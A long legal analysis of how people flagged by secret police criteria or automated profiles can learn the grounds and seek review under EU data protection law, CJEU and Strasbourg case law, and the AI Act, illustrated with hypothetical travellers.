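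The Court ruled in *Comdribus* (C-371/24) on 19 March 2026 that Article 10 of the Directive allows police to process biometric data only where this is strictly necessary. Suspicion alone does not prove strict necessity, and police must assess each case. eucrim's *ECJ Clarifies Limits on Police Collection of Suspects' Biometrics* (2026) lists relevant factors, including the seriousness of the suspected offence, links with other proceedings and the person's criminal record.

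National law must also oblige the police to state their reasons in every case. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest March 2026* (2026), the statement may be brief if it is clear enough. Later court review cannot make up for the lack of this duty. If the police give their reasons only after HW sues, he has to decide whether to sue without knowing them.

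The Court derived the duty to give reasons partly from Article 54. Paragraph 68, reproduced in *CJEU Case C-371/24 / Judgment* (2026) by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), explains that people need to know the grounds in order to exercise their right to a judicial remedy. Article 54 is therefore more useful than its short text suggests, because a right to sue can entail a right to reasons beforehand.

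Governments argued at the hearing that writing reasons each time would hamper investigations. The Advocate General replied that the burden would not be excessive, because police may not collect biometric data systematically anyway. He added that reasons are especially important when no court approves the collection in advance. EDRi's *Climate justice action repression vs EU data protection law* (2025), a commentary on his opinion, warns that police may respond with standard phrases. A phrase such as "Collection is strictly necessary for the investigation" would be short and clear, but HW could not tell from it why the police needed his fingerprints when they already knew his name.

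### Does Comdribus apply to profiling?

Article 10 probably applies directly if a camera flags Nora by recognising her face, because the system processes biometric data to identify her. The same is true of a profile that uses health data or ethnic origin. Most booking data are not sensitive in this sense, so the police need only show under Article 8 that processing them is necessary, not that it is strictly necessary.

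Nora's lawyer could still argue that the duty to give reasons does not depend on Article 10 alone. Articles 47 and 54 protect everyone whose data the police process. In paragraph 68 of *Comdribus* the Court relied on its 2024 judgment in *Bezirkshauptmannschaft Landeck* (C-548/21), about Austrian police who tried to unlock a man's phone without telling him. In *Landeck* the Court used Articles 13 and 54 to require the authorities to tell people the grounds for authorising access to their phones, once this could no longer harm the investigation. The Advocate General's point about prior approval also supports this argument, because no court approves a flag before officers act on it.

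The police have two good replies. First, giving HW reasons revealed little, because he was in custody and knew what the police wanted from him. Explaining a flag may reveal the criterion behind it, and Articles 13 and 15 allow Member States to restrict information to prevent that. Second, the Court considered the burden of giving reasons acceptable because biometric collection must not be systematic. An automated assessment covers every passenger by design, and no unit could write 100,000 statements of reasons a month.

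The argument about numbers is weak if the duty begins only when the unit passes on a flag. In the earlier example of 100,000 passengers, the rule flagged 48, and a staff member had to review each one anyway. Writing two sentences about each match she confirms would take her little extra time. Secrecy is a stronger objection, but it supports delaying or shortening the explanation to Nora, not failing to record any reasons. A court could therefore reasonably extend *Comdribus* to flags that the police act on, while still allowing restrictions, although the ruling itself does not require this.

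### What does the European Court of Human Rights require?

If Nora's flag came from a national security activity, she has to rely on the European Convention on Human Rights instead of the Charter. The Strasbourg court also accepts secret evidence. It judges the proceedings as a whole and asks whether other safeguards make up for the disadvantage to the person.

Václav Regner, a senior official at the Czech defence ministry, lost his security clearance because of an intelligence report that neither he nor his lawyer could see. The Czech courts could read the whole file and order disclosure if they found the secrecy unjustified. In *Regner v Czech Republic* (2017), the Strasbourg court held by ten votes to seven that he had received a fair hearing. It thought it would have been desirable for the Czech courts to explain the accusations to him, if only briefly, but their failure to do so did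 not make the hearing unfair.

The result was different in *Muhammad and Muhammad v Romania* (2020). A Romanian court ordered the expulsion of two Pakistani students for alleged links with terrorism. The students were told only which articles of the law they had supposedly breached, although the intelligence service described their alleged activities in a press release. Their lawyers lacked the clearance to read the file. The Strasbourg court found that Romania had violated the procedural rights that the Convention gives foreigners facing expulsion. It explained that the less a person learns, the stronger the other safeguards must be, and that review by a judge was not enough here.

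Nora can therefore insist on the essence of the grounds under EU law, but under the Convention she can do so only if the remaining safeguards are too weak without it. A government that moves a case from EU law to national security may then be able to withhold even the essence.

Both students and Mr Regner knew that an authority had acted against them. The Strasbourg court has separate case law for people who never find out. Roman Zakharov, a Russian publisher, complained in 2006 that mobile phone companies had to give the security service direct access to calls. He could not prove that anyone had listened to his own calls. In *Roman Zakharov v Russia* (2015), the court accepted his complaint anyway, because the system could affect any mobile phone user and Russian law offered no effective remedy. People could sue only if they had evidence of interception, and nobody was required to give them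 that evidence.

A state can solve this problem by telling people afterwards that they were under surveillance, or by letting anyone who suspects surveillance go to a court that will investigate without requiring proof. The United Kingdom chose the second option with its Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the Strasbourg court accepted that such a remedy can work and may even offer better guarantees than notification. It required the body to be independent of the government, follow a fair procedure and give reasoned, binding decisions.

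The same judgment is also relevant to secret criteria. British intelligence searched intercepted communications using "selectors", such as email addresses. The court found a violation of the right to private life partly because warrant applications did not have to state the categories of selectors to be used, and because the authorities did not need prior internal approval for selectors linked to particular people. This suggests that secret criteria need checking before an authority uses them, and that a later remedy does not make up for the lack of a prior check.

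If Nora's country had such a tribunal, a man whom police had secretly followed from the airport could ask it to investigate. He would not need proof, but he would have to suspect something first.

### Who should examine the secret material?

Courts have several ways to examine material without showing it to the claimant. When that material is an algorithm, whoever examines it must also be able to understand it.

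| Technique | Who sees the secret material | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed procedure before a judge alone | The judge | An independent check of the file | Nobody argues against the police |
| Special advocate | The judge and a lawyer appointed for the claimant's interests | Objections and cross-examination | The advocate can hardly ask the claimant anything |
| Cleared counsel | The judge and the claimant's own lawyer | A lawyer who already knows the claimant's case | The lawyer may have to keep it from the client |
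| Summary | The judge sees everything and the claimant a shortened version | The claimant can answer | It may omit what matters |
| Court-appointed expert | The judge and the expert | Tests of the data and the software | The expert does not represent the claimant |

ZZ's case shows how special advocates work. He received two advocates after the Home Secretary objected to showing him certain evidence. They discussed the open evidence with him, then read the closed evidence and argued on his behalf in hearings that he and his own lawyers could not attend. Once they had read the closed evidence, they needed SIAC's permission to discuss the case with him, and the Home Secretary could object to any message they wanted to send. ZZ could write to them through a lawyer, but without permission they could only acknowledge the letter.

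The special advocates could still argue that a document did not need to be secret, cross-examine witnesses and point out contradictions. The Home Secretary also had to file any evidence he knew of that helped ZZ. If he refused to provide a summary that SIAC had ordered, SIAC could forbid him to rely on the material.

Someone who challenges an algorithm needs a technical expert as well as a good lawyer. A special advocate might read the weights of a statistical model and not know what to ask about them. An expert could run Nora's booking through the same version of the software, change "cash" to "card", and see whether the flag disappears. The expert could also check how often similar flags had been correct, and whether the model flagged one ethnic group much more often than others. A judge could order these tests without showing Nora the code.

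For that, the police would have to preserve and produce:

- the data the system used about Nora, including any database entry
- the version of the criteria or model that assessed her, with the weights and threshold
- the reviewer's notes and the logs of what the reviewer looked at
- the results of earlier flags of the same kind, including those that led to nothing
- enough of the program, or access to a working copy, for the expert to repeat the assessment.

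If the police have deleted the old version of the model, the judge can no longer test their explanation. Under the approach in *Kadi II*, the police bear the consequences.

The court should use the expert together with a summary and, where possible, a special advocate. An expert might find that paying cash raised Nora's score, but only Nora can explain why she did so.

### The essence of the grounds for a score

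Suppose the model that assessed Nora is designed to identify people who carry money for a terrorist group. She scores 0.83, above the threshold of 0.80, and the judge accepts that full disclosure would harm State security. The police must still give her the essence of the grounds. The following three statements are invented examples of what they might send.

A useless version:

> An automated assessment found an increased risk of involvement in terrorist financing. We cannot provide further details for reasons of State security.

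This gives only the conclusion, so Nora can deny it but has nothing specific to answer. SIAC's open judgment left ZZ in a similar position on the critical issues.

A better but inadequate version:

> A statistical model scored your booking 0.83. We examine bookings that score 0.80 or more. The model uses payment, itinerary, baggage and contact details.

This reveals the exact threshold, which the police might have good reason to hide, but Nora still does not know which facts about her mattered. She cannot tell whether to explain her payment, correct her telephone number or produce a receipt for her bag.

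An adequate version:

> The model compares bookings with those of people who carried money for terrorist groups. You scored above the limit mainly because you paid cash for a one-way ticket from an agent several of those people had used. A member of staff reviewed the match and found no other evidence against you. In the past year, officers searched 40 passengers with similar scores and found something on one.

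Nora can answer this by showing that her bank card had stopped working and that the travel agent is the only one in her relatives' town. Her lawyer can argue that one success in 40 searches is too low a rate. The police still withhold the weights, the threshold, the names of the earlier passengers and any tip about the agent.

The police would object that even this reveals their method, and *ZZ* allows them to protect investigation methods. The dispute is whether a criterion belongs to the grounds or to the evidence. When an informant accuses ZZ of attending a meeting, a judge can separate the two, because ZZ's attendance is the ground and the informant's report is the evidence. They are harder to separate in a profile, because the facts about Nora that raised her score are also part of the method.

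Those facts should count as grounds. Without them she would have nothing to contest, and the Court's guarantee would not help anyone flagged by a profile. The weights, the threshold and the past cases used to train the model are closer to evidence. If one fact is too sensitive to disclose, such as the name of the travel agent, the police could describe it as "where you bought the ticket" or stop relying on it.

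If they stop relying on it, somebody has to recalculate the score. Suppose the travel agent contributed 0.07 and the model adds its weights together. Without the agent, Nora scores 0.76, which is below the threshold. The rule in *Kadi II* that one sound reason is enough does not fit a score very well, because each fact can be accurate and relevant without being sufficient by itself. The judge has to see the calculation to know whether the remaining facts still justify the flag.

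Police who cannot tell which facts raised the score might be tempted to guess at a plausible explanation. An expert can test it by changing the facts it names and running the model again. If Nora's score stays at 0.83 when her payment is changed from cash to card, paying in cash was not the reason for the score.

### When must a criminal court disregard the evidence?

Prosecutors may use evidence obtained with a secret technique to convict someone. The leading EU case is *M.N.* (C-670/22), which concerned EncroChat, a company selling encrypted phones that criminals often used. French police, with Dutch help, installed a Trojan program on the phones through a fake update and read the messages of thousands of users. German police obtained the data on users in Germany from a Europol server, and prosecutors in Frankfurt later issued European Investigation Orders, formal requests for evidence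 from another Member State, so that they could use the data in German trials.

France kept the technique secret on military grounds, so a defendant could not inspect how the program worked, though they could ask whether it had copied every message correctly. The Regional Court of Berlin, which was trying M.N. for drug trafficking, referred questions to the Court of Justice.

The Court ruled on 30 April 2024 that prosecutors could request data whose integrity nobody could yet verify, as long as the later trial was fair. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled in EncroChat Case* explains that the Court also required the criminal court to disregard evidence if the defendant cannot "comment effectively" on it and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact. If either condition is not met, national law largely determines whether unlawfully obtained evidence is admissible.

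The Court did not specify which data the defence must receive or what effective comment involves. *Europos Sąjungos Teisingumo Teismo 2024 m. balandžio 30 d. sprendimas EncroChat byloje*, a Lithuanian article on the judgment, argues that defendants who cannot learn the essential technical characteristics of the method have no effective opportunity to comment, so the evidence is inadmissible in Lithuania. A prosecutor could answer that a defendant who doesn't know how the Trojan worked can still recognise his own messages, point out that some are missing and compare the messages with what is on other phones.

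That answer is much less convincing for the output of a statistical model. Suppose a prosecutor relies on software that calculates a 94% probability that a defendant wrote anonymous messages organising a drug shipment. The defendant can deny writing them, but he cannot check the figure without information about the method, the comparison texts and the error rate. If little else connects him to the messages, the court should disregard the figure unless the defence gets enough information to test it.

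An airport flag will seldom meet the second part of the test. If officers had found two kilos of cocaine in Nora's bag, the drugs would be the main evidence, and she could have them analysed and explain how they got there. She could argue that an unlawful flag made the search unlawful, but national law would mostly determine whether the court had to exclude the drugs. The flag would become important if the prosecutor also used it to prove that she knew about the drugs, by telling the court that "the system identified her as a courier". Her lawyer would then need the criteria and the error rate to show how little such a match proves.

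Sometimes the trial court cannot examine the technique or its legal basis either. Fair Trials' *Gert Raal Margus Reudolph v. Estonia Joint Written Intervention* (2026), submitted to the Strasbourg court in August, concerns intercepted communications that reached Estonia through the United States. Lithuania had accessed them, but the US documents did not name it, and the data came without the Lithuanian court authorisations. Fair Trials also drew the Strasbourg court's attention to a lawyer's article alleging that the US and Lithuanian authorities had materially misstated the facts. A closed procedure in Estonia would do little to help the defendants, because the Estonian court does not have the documents it would need to review.

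## Can a supervisory authority check on the person's behalf?

Nora wants someone to look at her file before she pays for a lawsuit. The police answered her access request with the letter that neither confirms nor denies anything. Article 17 of the Law Enforcement Directive lets her exercise her rights indirectly, through the supervisory authority. The authority can read what the police withhold from her, but national law may allow it to tell her only that it has checked.

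### How an indirect check works

Article 17 applies when the police use an exception in national law to withhold information, restrict access or conceal why they refused to correct or erase something. They must then tell the person that she can go through the authority. The check has four steps:

1. Nora writes to the authority and encloses the letter from the police.
2. The authority obtains her data from the police. Article 47 also entitles it to "all information necessary for the performance of its tasks", and Article 15(4) gives it the reasons the police recorded for refusing her access.
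3. It decides whether the processing was lawful. If not, it can order the police to correct or erase the data, or ban the processing.
4. It tells Nora at least that it has made all necessary verifications or carried out a review, and that she can go to court.

The EU legislature meant access through a supervisory authority to be an extra protection. The EU's 2008 rules for police data let Member States choose between direct access and access through an authority, as Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues explain in their study for EDRi. The Directive made direct access the rule. Under Article 17, people may "also" exercise their rights through the authority when national law limits their direct rights.

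### BA and the ten demonstrations

Belgium kept indirect access as the only route to police data. The Court of Justice examined the consequences in *Ligue des droits humains ASBL v Organe de contrôle de l'information policière* (C-333/22, 2023).

The case concerned a man called BA in the court papers, who worked part-time for a charity. In 2016 he needed a security clearance to help set up and dismantle installations for the European Development Days, an event in Brussels. Belgium's National Security Authority refused it because, according to the data it had received, he had taken part in ten demonstrations between 2007 and 2016. BA did not appeal.

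In February 2020 BA's lawyer wrote to the Supervisory Body for Police Information (COC), the Belgian supervisory authority for the police. The lawyer asked it to find out who was processing BA's data and to order them to give BA access. The COC replied that BA had only an indirect right of access and that it would check the General National Data Bank, which all Belgian police services use.

In June the COC said by email that it had carried out the necessary verifications. It added, "If necessary, the personal data have been amended or erased." BA could not tell from this whether the police still had the demonstrations on file, whether they had ever been entitled to record them, or whether the COC had changed anything.

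Belgian law gave the COC little choice. Article 42 of the 2018 data protection law requires people to send requests about police data to the COC, which may tell them "only" that it has carried out the necessary verifications. The law lets the COC add some contextual information, in categories that a royal decree was to define, but no such decree existed when the case reached the Court of Justice.

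BA and the Ligue des droits humains went to court in Brussels, where the judge held that he had no jurisdiction. On appeal, the Brussels Court of Appeal noted that BA could sue neither the police nor the COC. Belgian law allowed an action against the police but not against the COC, and BA could not sue the police because the law had entrusted his rights to the COC. Even if he had been able to sue, neither he nor a judge could tell from the COC's email whether it had done its job. The appeal court therefore asked the Court of Justice whether BA must have a remedy against the COC, and whether such a short reply was compatible with the Charter.

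### Closing a check is a decision

Article 53 of the Directive entitles people to a judicial remedy against a "legally binding decision" of a supervisory authority that concerns them. It was not obvious that the COC had made one. Its email did not order BA to do anything or reject anything he had claimed, and recital 86 excludes opinions and advice from the right to sue.

The Court held on 16 November 2023 that an authority makes a decision when it tells someone the result of its check. The authority is also telling him that it has decided to close the check, and this necessarily affects his legal position. This is true whether or not the authority found the processing lawful or took corrective measures.

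A judge must therefore be able to review the merits of that decision, including whether the authority made "all necessary verifications" and how it used its corrective powers. So Nora can sue the authority as well as the police, and argue that it did not check thoroughly enough.

### When is a one-sentence reply enough?

The Court also upheld Article 17(3), which permits the minimal reply. It accepted that such a reply can limit the right to an effective remedy, but considered the limit lawful if national law meets the conditions in paragraphs 63 to 70.

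First, a minimal reply cannot be the rule for everyone. Article 17(3) permits it in certain cases but, as paragraph 63 makes clear, not "in all circumstances". Belgium's law is hard to reconcile with this, because it provides for the authority to tell people "only" that it has made the verifications, while the Directive requires it to tell them "at least" that much.

Paragraphs 64 and 65 require the legislature to weigh the reasons for secrecy against the person's rights. If someone needs more information to decide whether to sue, and disclosing it would not harm an investigation or another protected interest, national law must allow the authority to disclose it. BA had a good case for disclosure because he had known about the ten demonstrations since 2016, when the National Security Authority gave them as its reason. Confirming that the police had them on file would have revealed very little.

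Paragraph 66 applies the weighing to individual cases. As far as possible, the law must leave the authority some discretion to tell the person, at least briefly, what it found and what it corrected. The authority first holds a "confidential dialogue" with the police. In Nora's case, the police might object to revealing the combination of cash, ticket and baggage, but not to telling her that police databases contain nothing about her. After considering any objections, the authority itself decides what to tell her.

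The remaining paragraphs deal with cases where even this is too risky and the person gets only the minimal reply. A court must then be able to make up for what the reply leaves out:

- It must review whether there were good reasons for saying so little, and whether the authority carried out its check properly (paragraph 67). It needs "full jurisdiction", so it can examine every relevant question of fact and law.
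- Its procedure must protect legitimate secrets while sufficiently respecting the person's right to be heard and to answer the other side (paragraph 68).
- It must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence on which the authority based its check, and the conclusions the authority drew (paragraph 69).
- It must receive the reasons that the police recorded under Article 15(4) for restricting access (paragraph 70). The European Parliament had suggested this in its observations.

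The Court did not settle whether BA himself must learn the essence of the grounds. It cited *ZZ* for the judge's powers, but did not repeat the rule that the person must learn the essence "in any event". A government could argue that this rule protects people against whom an authority has used secret grounds, and that the COC used none against BA. BA has the better argument, because paragraph 64 requires national law to respect the essence of his right to judicial protection, and he can hardly exercise his right to be heard about a check if he knows nothing about its findings.

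### Does an authority that checks the data also check the model?

The COC described its work for BA as checking his data against the police databases. Suppose an authority does the same for Nora. It finds that the booking is accurate, the software applied the rule correctly, a member of staff reviewed the match and the unit deleted the data on time. It then writes to tell Nora that it has made all necessary verifications. But it has not checked whether the rule about cash and one-way tickets was lawful, which is what she most needs to know.

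The police could defend such a narrow check by arguing that Article 17 lets Nora exercise her own rights through the authority, and that those rights concern her data. The provision on her right of access does not mention criteria, so an authority acting for her should not need them. If the authority wants to inspect the rule, it can open a separate investigation.

The wording of the Directive supports a wider check. Article 46(1)(g) requires the authority to check the lawfulness of the "processing", which includes using Nora's booking data to see whether she fits the rule. To decide whether the police must erase the flag, the authority also needs to read the rule that produced it. Article 47 gives it access to all the information it needs, with no exception for source code, weights or thresholds.

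C-333/22 did not involve an automated assessment, but Nora can still rely on it in court. Under paragraph 69, the judge must be able to examine the evidence on which the authority based its check. If the authority never asked for the criteria, that evidence will not include them. Nora should therefore argue that the check was incomplete because looking at the criteria was one of the "necessary" verifications. A court that agrees could send the case back to the authority.

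Reading the rule might still not be enough to detect discrimination, which seldom shows in one person's file. The authority would have to examine a large sample of flags, or run test bookings through the software, to find out whether the rule flags one ethnic group far more often than others. It would therefore have to inspect the whole system in response to one traveller's letter.

Few authorities have the staff for such checks. In its January 2026 contribution to the Commission's evaluation of the Directive, the EDPB reported that 20 of the 27 national authorities faced specific problems with expertise or IT resources when supervising police and similar bodies. Sixteen had inadequate IT resources, and nine lacked expertise in the technologies that police use. One authority suggested that authorities should have their own access to police IT systems or test versions of them, which anyone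 checking a model would need.

The EDPB has a pool of outside experts who can help, but no authority had used it for police matters. Almost all said they had not needed to, which is surprising when so many lack expertise. One said its national law requires proceedings to be in the national language.

Even an authority that finds a fault may leave the system running. One authority told the EDPB that some police systems could not technically comply with data protection law in full, and that it took no measures if the police absolutely needed the system for their work. In some of these cases, the authority and the police agreed on an alternative. A police force that bought a model it cannot explain could also argue that it needs the system and cannot make it fully comply, although the Directive contains no such exemption.

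### Would a complaint reveal more?

Nora could instead send the authority a complaint under Article 52. The authority would have to tell her the outcome, and the Directive has no provision allowing it to answer a complaint with only the minimal reply.

One authority told the EDPB that this might be a flaw in the Directive. The police could have the same good reasons for secrecy in both procedures, but the authority might be unable to consider them when it decides a complaint. The concern is reasonable, because a member of a smuggling ring could complain as easily as Nora.

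Authorities also disagree about whether an indirect request is a kind of complaint, and some treat complaints as indirect requests. Nora should therefore write that she is complaining about the criteria and wants to know the outcome. If the authority still treats her letter as an indirect request and sends the minimal reply, she can challenge that reply in court under C-333/22.

### Belgium after the ruling

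The COC concluded from C-333/22 that Belgium should give up compulsory indirect access and let people ask the police directly, a change it had sought for about five years. In January 2026, it reported in its reply to the Commission's questionnaire that the law had not changed (EDPB, *Report on the application of the LED under Article 62 LED*, 2026). The COC still had to end every check with the standard phrase, and said it was "absurd" that people had to sue it over that phrase.

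In 2025, the Brussels Court of Appeal decided that changing the data protection law was a matter for the Belgian legislature, and that courts could not set the law aside or apply the Directive directly. This is a cautious view, because EU law normally requires national judges to disregard a national rule that conflicts with a sufficiently clear EU right.

The Court of Justice interpreted the Directive, found nothing that made Article 17(3) invalid, and left the Belgian court to apply its answer. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues overstate the ruling when they write that it declared the Belgian right of access contrary to the Directive. If the Court had rejected the Belgian rule that plainly, the appeal court would have found it harder to wait for the legislature.

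### How many people ask, and what comes of it

Belgium's figures are the most informative because the COC supervises only the police and a few related bodies, including the passenger information unit. If Nora had landed in Brussels, the COC would have handled her request.

| COC | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to August |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Indirect requests | 555 | 549 | 565 | 516 |
| Complaints | 29 | 34 | 34 | 38 |
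| Inspections on its own initiative | 21 | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| Decisions challenged in court | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

People made 2,185 indirect requests in this period and challenged five COC decisions, some of which may not have concerned indirect access. Three cases were still pending, and a court had dismissed one as inadmissible. In the fifth, the court upheld the COC's decision at least in part. The small number of lawsuits does not show that people were satisfied, because someone who receives only the standard phrase cannot know whether a lawsuit is worth the cost.

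No one knows how many requests led to a correction. In its questionnaire, the Commission asked authorities how many requests they received, but not what they found. The COC reported three warnings, seven orders to comply and eleven limits or bans on processing, but did not link them to particular requests. It may also have had the police erase many entries informally, which these figures would not show.

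The COC has 12 posts, and by its own estimate eight or nine people can work fully on supervision. Each of them has an average of more than 60 indirect requests a year to handle, and they also oversee the federal police and 178 local forces. The COC has one IT expert, and it wrote that keeping up with all the technologies the police were using or trying out was "simply impossible", for prosecutors and investigating judges as well as for itself. Inspections on its own initiative, the kind most likely to uncover a faulty model, fell from 21 in 2022 to 14 in 2024.

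Demand varies widely between countries. Luxembourg's two authorities received 13 indirect requests in the whole period, according to the reply published by the EDPB (2026). France's data protection authority, CNIL (2025), counted 24,947 requests in its yearly overview, but these include requests about bank records as well as police files. Across the EU, nine authorities reported an increase since the previous review and nine reported a decrease.

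Four authorities, including Poland's, told the EDPB that their countries had not implemented Article 17 at all. A traveller flagged in Poland has no national procedure that clearly corresponds to the indirect check.

Of the 27 authorities, 23 considered their powers of investigation effective, but the exceptions matter for secret assessments. One authority reported that some police and similar bodies had refused to hand over information or had insisted that it inspect the material on their premises. It could not force them to comply without going to court. In some cases it could not investigate a past violation because the logs had been deleted automatically.

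Authorities rarely use their strongest power, which is to limit or ban processing. The EDPB's table, which covers 26 countries with a few gaps, lists 18 limits and bans in more than three and a half years, 11 of them in Belgium. Twenty countries reported none. Some authorities explained that they had few complaints, or that the police changed their behaviour once the authority pointed out a problem.

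A supervisory authority can also close a case without examining anything on the person's behalf. Estonia's authority did this in one case because it was not competent for processing outside EU law, as it explained in a reply published by the EDPB (2026). The EDPB's summary describes a different case, an opinion on a database, so authorities have dealt with this question at least twice.

### What EDRi's researchers found in five countries

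People need an indirect check mainly because police refuse direct access, so it matters how easily national law lets police refuse. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues compared the laws of Bulgaria, France, Germany, Greece and Slovenia. In Germany, they focused on Hamburg because police law differs between the federal states. They found that all five countries had grounds for restriction that were too broad or went beyond the Directive.

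| Country | Restrictions that the researchers criticised |
|---|---|
| Bulgaria | "Public order" is an extra, undefined ground, and the law does not require a restriction to be necessary and proportionate |
| France | People can reach some sensitive databases only through the authority |
| Germany (Hamburg) | A general exception covers data that came from intelligence services or went to them |
| Greece | Police may restrict rights to "enable" them to perform their duties, and to protect third parties' legitimate interests |
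| Slovenia | Police must refuse access if it would reveal a covert measure, although the Directive never obliges them to refuse |

EDRi, which campaigns against what it considers excessive police surveillance, published the study in May 2026. Its researchers did most of the work in 2023 and 2024, so some laws may have changed since. The findings about legislation are still fairly strong evidence, because anyone can compare a statute with the Directive. The study provides less evidence about practice. Of the five countries, only France publishes yearly figures on indirect requests, and for the other four the researchers could not tell whether people found it easier to exercise their rights than before the Directive.

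The French rules also show how national law can fail to serve the purpose of C-333/22. If the CNIL concludes that it could safely give someone her data but the police object, it may tell her only that it has made the necessary verifications. Under paragraph 66 of the judgment, the authority decides whether to tell her more, after its dialogue with the police. A law that lets the police overrule the authority leaves it very little of the discretion the Court wanted it to have, even though France could reply that the same paragraph requires the authority to act within the limits of national law.

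The researchers found one French rule that other countries could copy. Police may restrict access to a database only if the order that created the database specifies which of the five grounds apply.

On 17 October 2024 the CNIL enforced that rule against the TAJ, France's criminal records database. The order for the TAJ did not specify restrictions, so the authorities had no right to withhold information from the people listed in it. Many of them did not know they were listed. The CNIL also found serious violations of the rights of access, correction and erasure, because of a large backlog of requests. It gave the controller until 31 October 2026 to comply. The researchers considered two years remarkably long for such basic duties.

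### The governments' view and the Commission's evaluation

The governments of the Member States are much more satisfied. In November 2025, their representatives in the Council of the European Union agreed on a text stating that the Directive "remains successful in providing adequate protection". They reported a growing number of requests, mainly for access and erasure, and described standard forms, contact points and special units that help people make these requests.

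Both accounts can be accurate, because the governments looked at whether police have procedures and answer reasonably quickly, while EDRi's researchers looked at how much the law lets police withhold. If the police send Nora their standard letter within a month, they have answered promptly, but she has learned nothing. The French backlog shows, however, that not every answer is prompt.

The Council also asked the EDPB for guidelines on what to tell people under Article 17(3). It did so two years after the judgment in C-333/22, so the governments evidently did not think the judgment had settled the question.

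The European Commission has to evaluate the Directive every four years. In its first report, in July 2022, it praised the level of protection but regretted that Member States had implemented the Directive unevenly, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission welcomes impact of Data Protection Law Enforcement Directive*. The report did not cover the police and criminal procedure laws that govern most police data processing.

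The Commission's second report was due in May 2026 and was meant to cover those laws, drawing on the EDPB's questionnaire and a study by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. For that study, the Agency was interviewing prosecutors, supervisory authorities, and police and similar bodies about how the Directive works in practice. The Commission's report was still pending when EDRi's study came out in May, and it is unclear whether the report or the Agency's study has been published since. The interviews could show what authorities do when they check a file, which the other evidence does not.

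### The activist whose data Europol deleted

A case from Europol, the EU's police agency, shows what can happen to a file while someone is trying to see it. The Law Enforcement Directive does not apply to EU agencies. Europol has its own regulation and its own supervisory authority, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS).

In 2018 the Dutch police sent data about a Dutch political activist to the German police and to Europol, labelling him a potential terrorist. He asked Europol for access to his data. Europol refused, and he complained to the EDPS, which decided the complaint (case 2020-0908) on 8 September 2022.

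According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues, the Dutch police had withdrawn the data, so Europol should already have deleted them, but the police had not properly told Europol. After the activist asked for access, the Dutch police suggested that Europol delete the data as a "solution to the problem", so that it would not have to disclose them to him. Europol did so, but the data could still be recovered. The EDPS warned that permanent deletion would have been a failure to cooperate with its investigation and a serious infringement of the Europol Regulation.

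Someone in the activist's position normally wants the data deleted. But deleting it before he or the authority has seen it also destroys the evidence of what the police recorded and whom they told. The German police had also received the label, and deleting it at Europol would not have removed it from their files.

BA faced a similar problem when the COC told him that data had been erased "if necessary". If the police had unlawfully kept a record of his demonstrations, he might have had a claim for compensation, but he would have needed proof that the record existed.

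Article 16(3) of the Law Enforcement Directive offers a way around this by requiring the police to restrict the use of data, instead of erasing them, when they are needed as evidence. Nora should ask for this when she first writes to the authority. She should also ask it to have the police preserve the logs and the version of the rule that flagged her, because the Directive does not expressly require the police to keep old versions of a rule.

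## What does the AI Act reveal, and to whom?

An authority that wants to check the software behind Nora's flag may find that the unit kept no old versions of it and that the supplier never explained how it works. The European Parliament and Council's *EU AI Act* (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, 2024) should make this less common, because it requires suppliers of high-risk systems to document how their products work and lets authorities read the documents. The public learns almost nothing about police systems under the Act. Nora gets one new right, to an explanation under Article 86, but national law can restrict it.

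Most of these duties do not bind the police until 2 December 2027, and systems already in service by then can have until August 2030 to comply.

The Act calls the supplier the "provider" and the police force that uses the system the "deployer". A market surveillance authority checks whether both comply. Once the duties apply, they distribute information as follows:

| Information | Police as user | Market surveillance authority | Public | Nora |
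|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Technical documentation | Only if the supplier shares it | Yes | No | No |
| Logs | Yes, if under their control | On request | No | No |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | They write it | The results | No | No |
| Entry in the EU database | Their own | Yes | No | No |
| Source code | No right to it | As a last resort | No | No |
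| Notice that the police use the system | They give it | No special rule | No special rule | Only as the Law Enforcement Directive provides |
| Explanation of the decision | They give it | No special rule | No | Yes, unless the law restricts it |

### Does Nora's rule count as artificial intelligence?

Software that applies a staff-written rule about cash and one-way tickets is probably not an AI system under the Act. Under Article 3, an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate predictions, decisions or similar outputs, and Recital 12 excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. If so, the Act would require no documentation or explanation, although a learned model could have delayed Nora at the airport for the same hour.

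The answer may change if an AI system found the rule. In one example from the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page, an AI system derives risk indicators from past data about groups of travellers. An ordinary rules engine then applies the indicators to named people and refers some of them for further checks. Neither part is high-risk alone, but the Commission would classify the combination as high-risk. The example concerns irregular migration, but the same reasoning applies to drug couriers. If the unit's analyst had used machine learning to find that couriers pay cash, and the unit ran the two tools together to select passengers, Nora could argue that the Act covers her rule.

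A police force that wants to stay outside the Act therefore has a reason to prefer short rules written by its own staff. A judge can at least read such rules, but only if someone makes the police produce them, which the AI Act will not do.

### Which police systems are high-risk?

Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 6 covers law enforcement, including profiling people to detect, investigate or prosecute crime. Point 7 covers migration and border control, including assessments of the risk a traveller poses. Some biometric systems fall under point 1.

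The Commission had to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026. It released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May and took comments until 23 June. The law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not strictly binding but will probably influence regulators. The examples may still change in a final version.

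Under the draft's approach, a model that gives Nora a score of 0.83 from her travel data and an AI system that flags Daniel's application for a travel authorisation are both high-risk. The camera that misread Tomas's number plate is not high-risk, because plate readers in the examples on the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page look for vehicles and do not profile people. Tomas would therefore get no explanation under the Act, even if officers had handcuffed him.

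The Commission also leaves out systems that predict where burglaries are likely, unless they link the prediction to identifiable people. Police may send a patrol to a street because of such a prediction and still stop Luca there. He would then have to challenge the officers' reasons for choosing him, because the prediction identified only the street.

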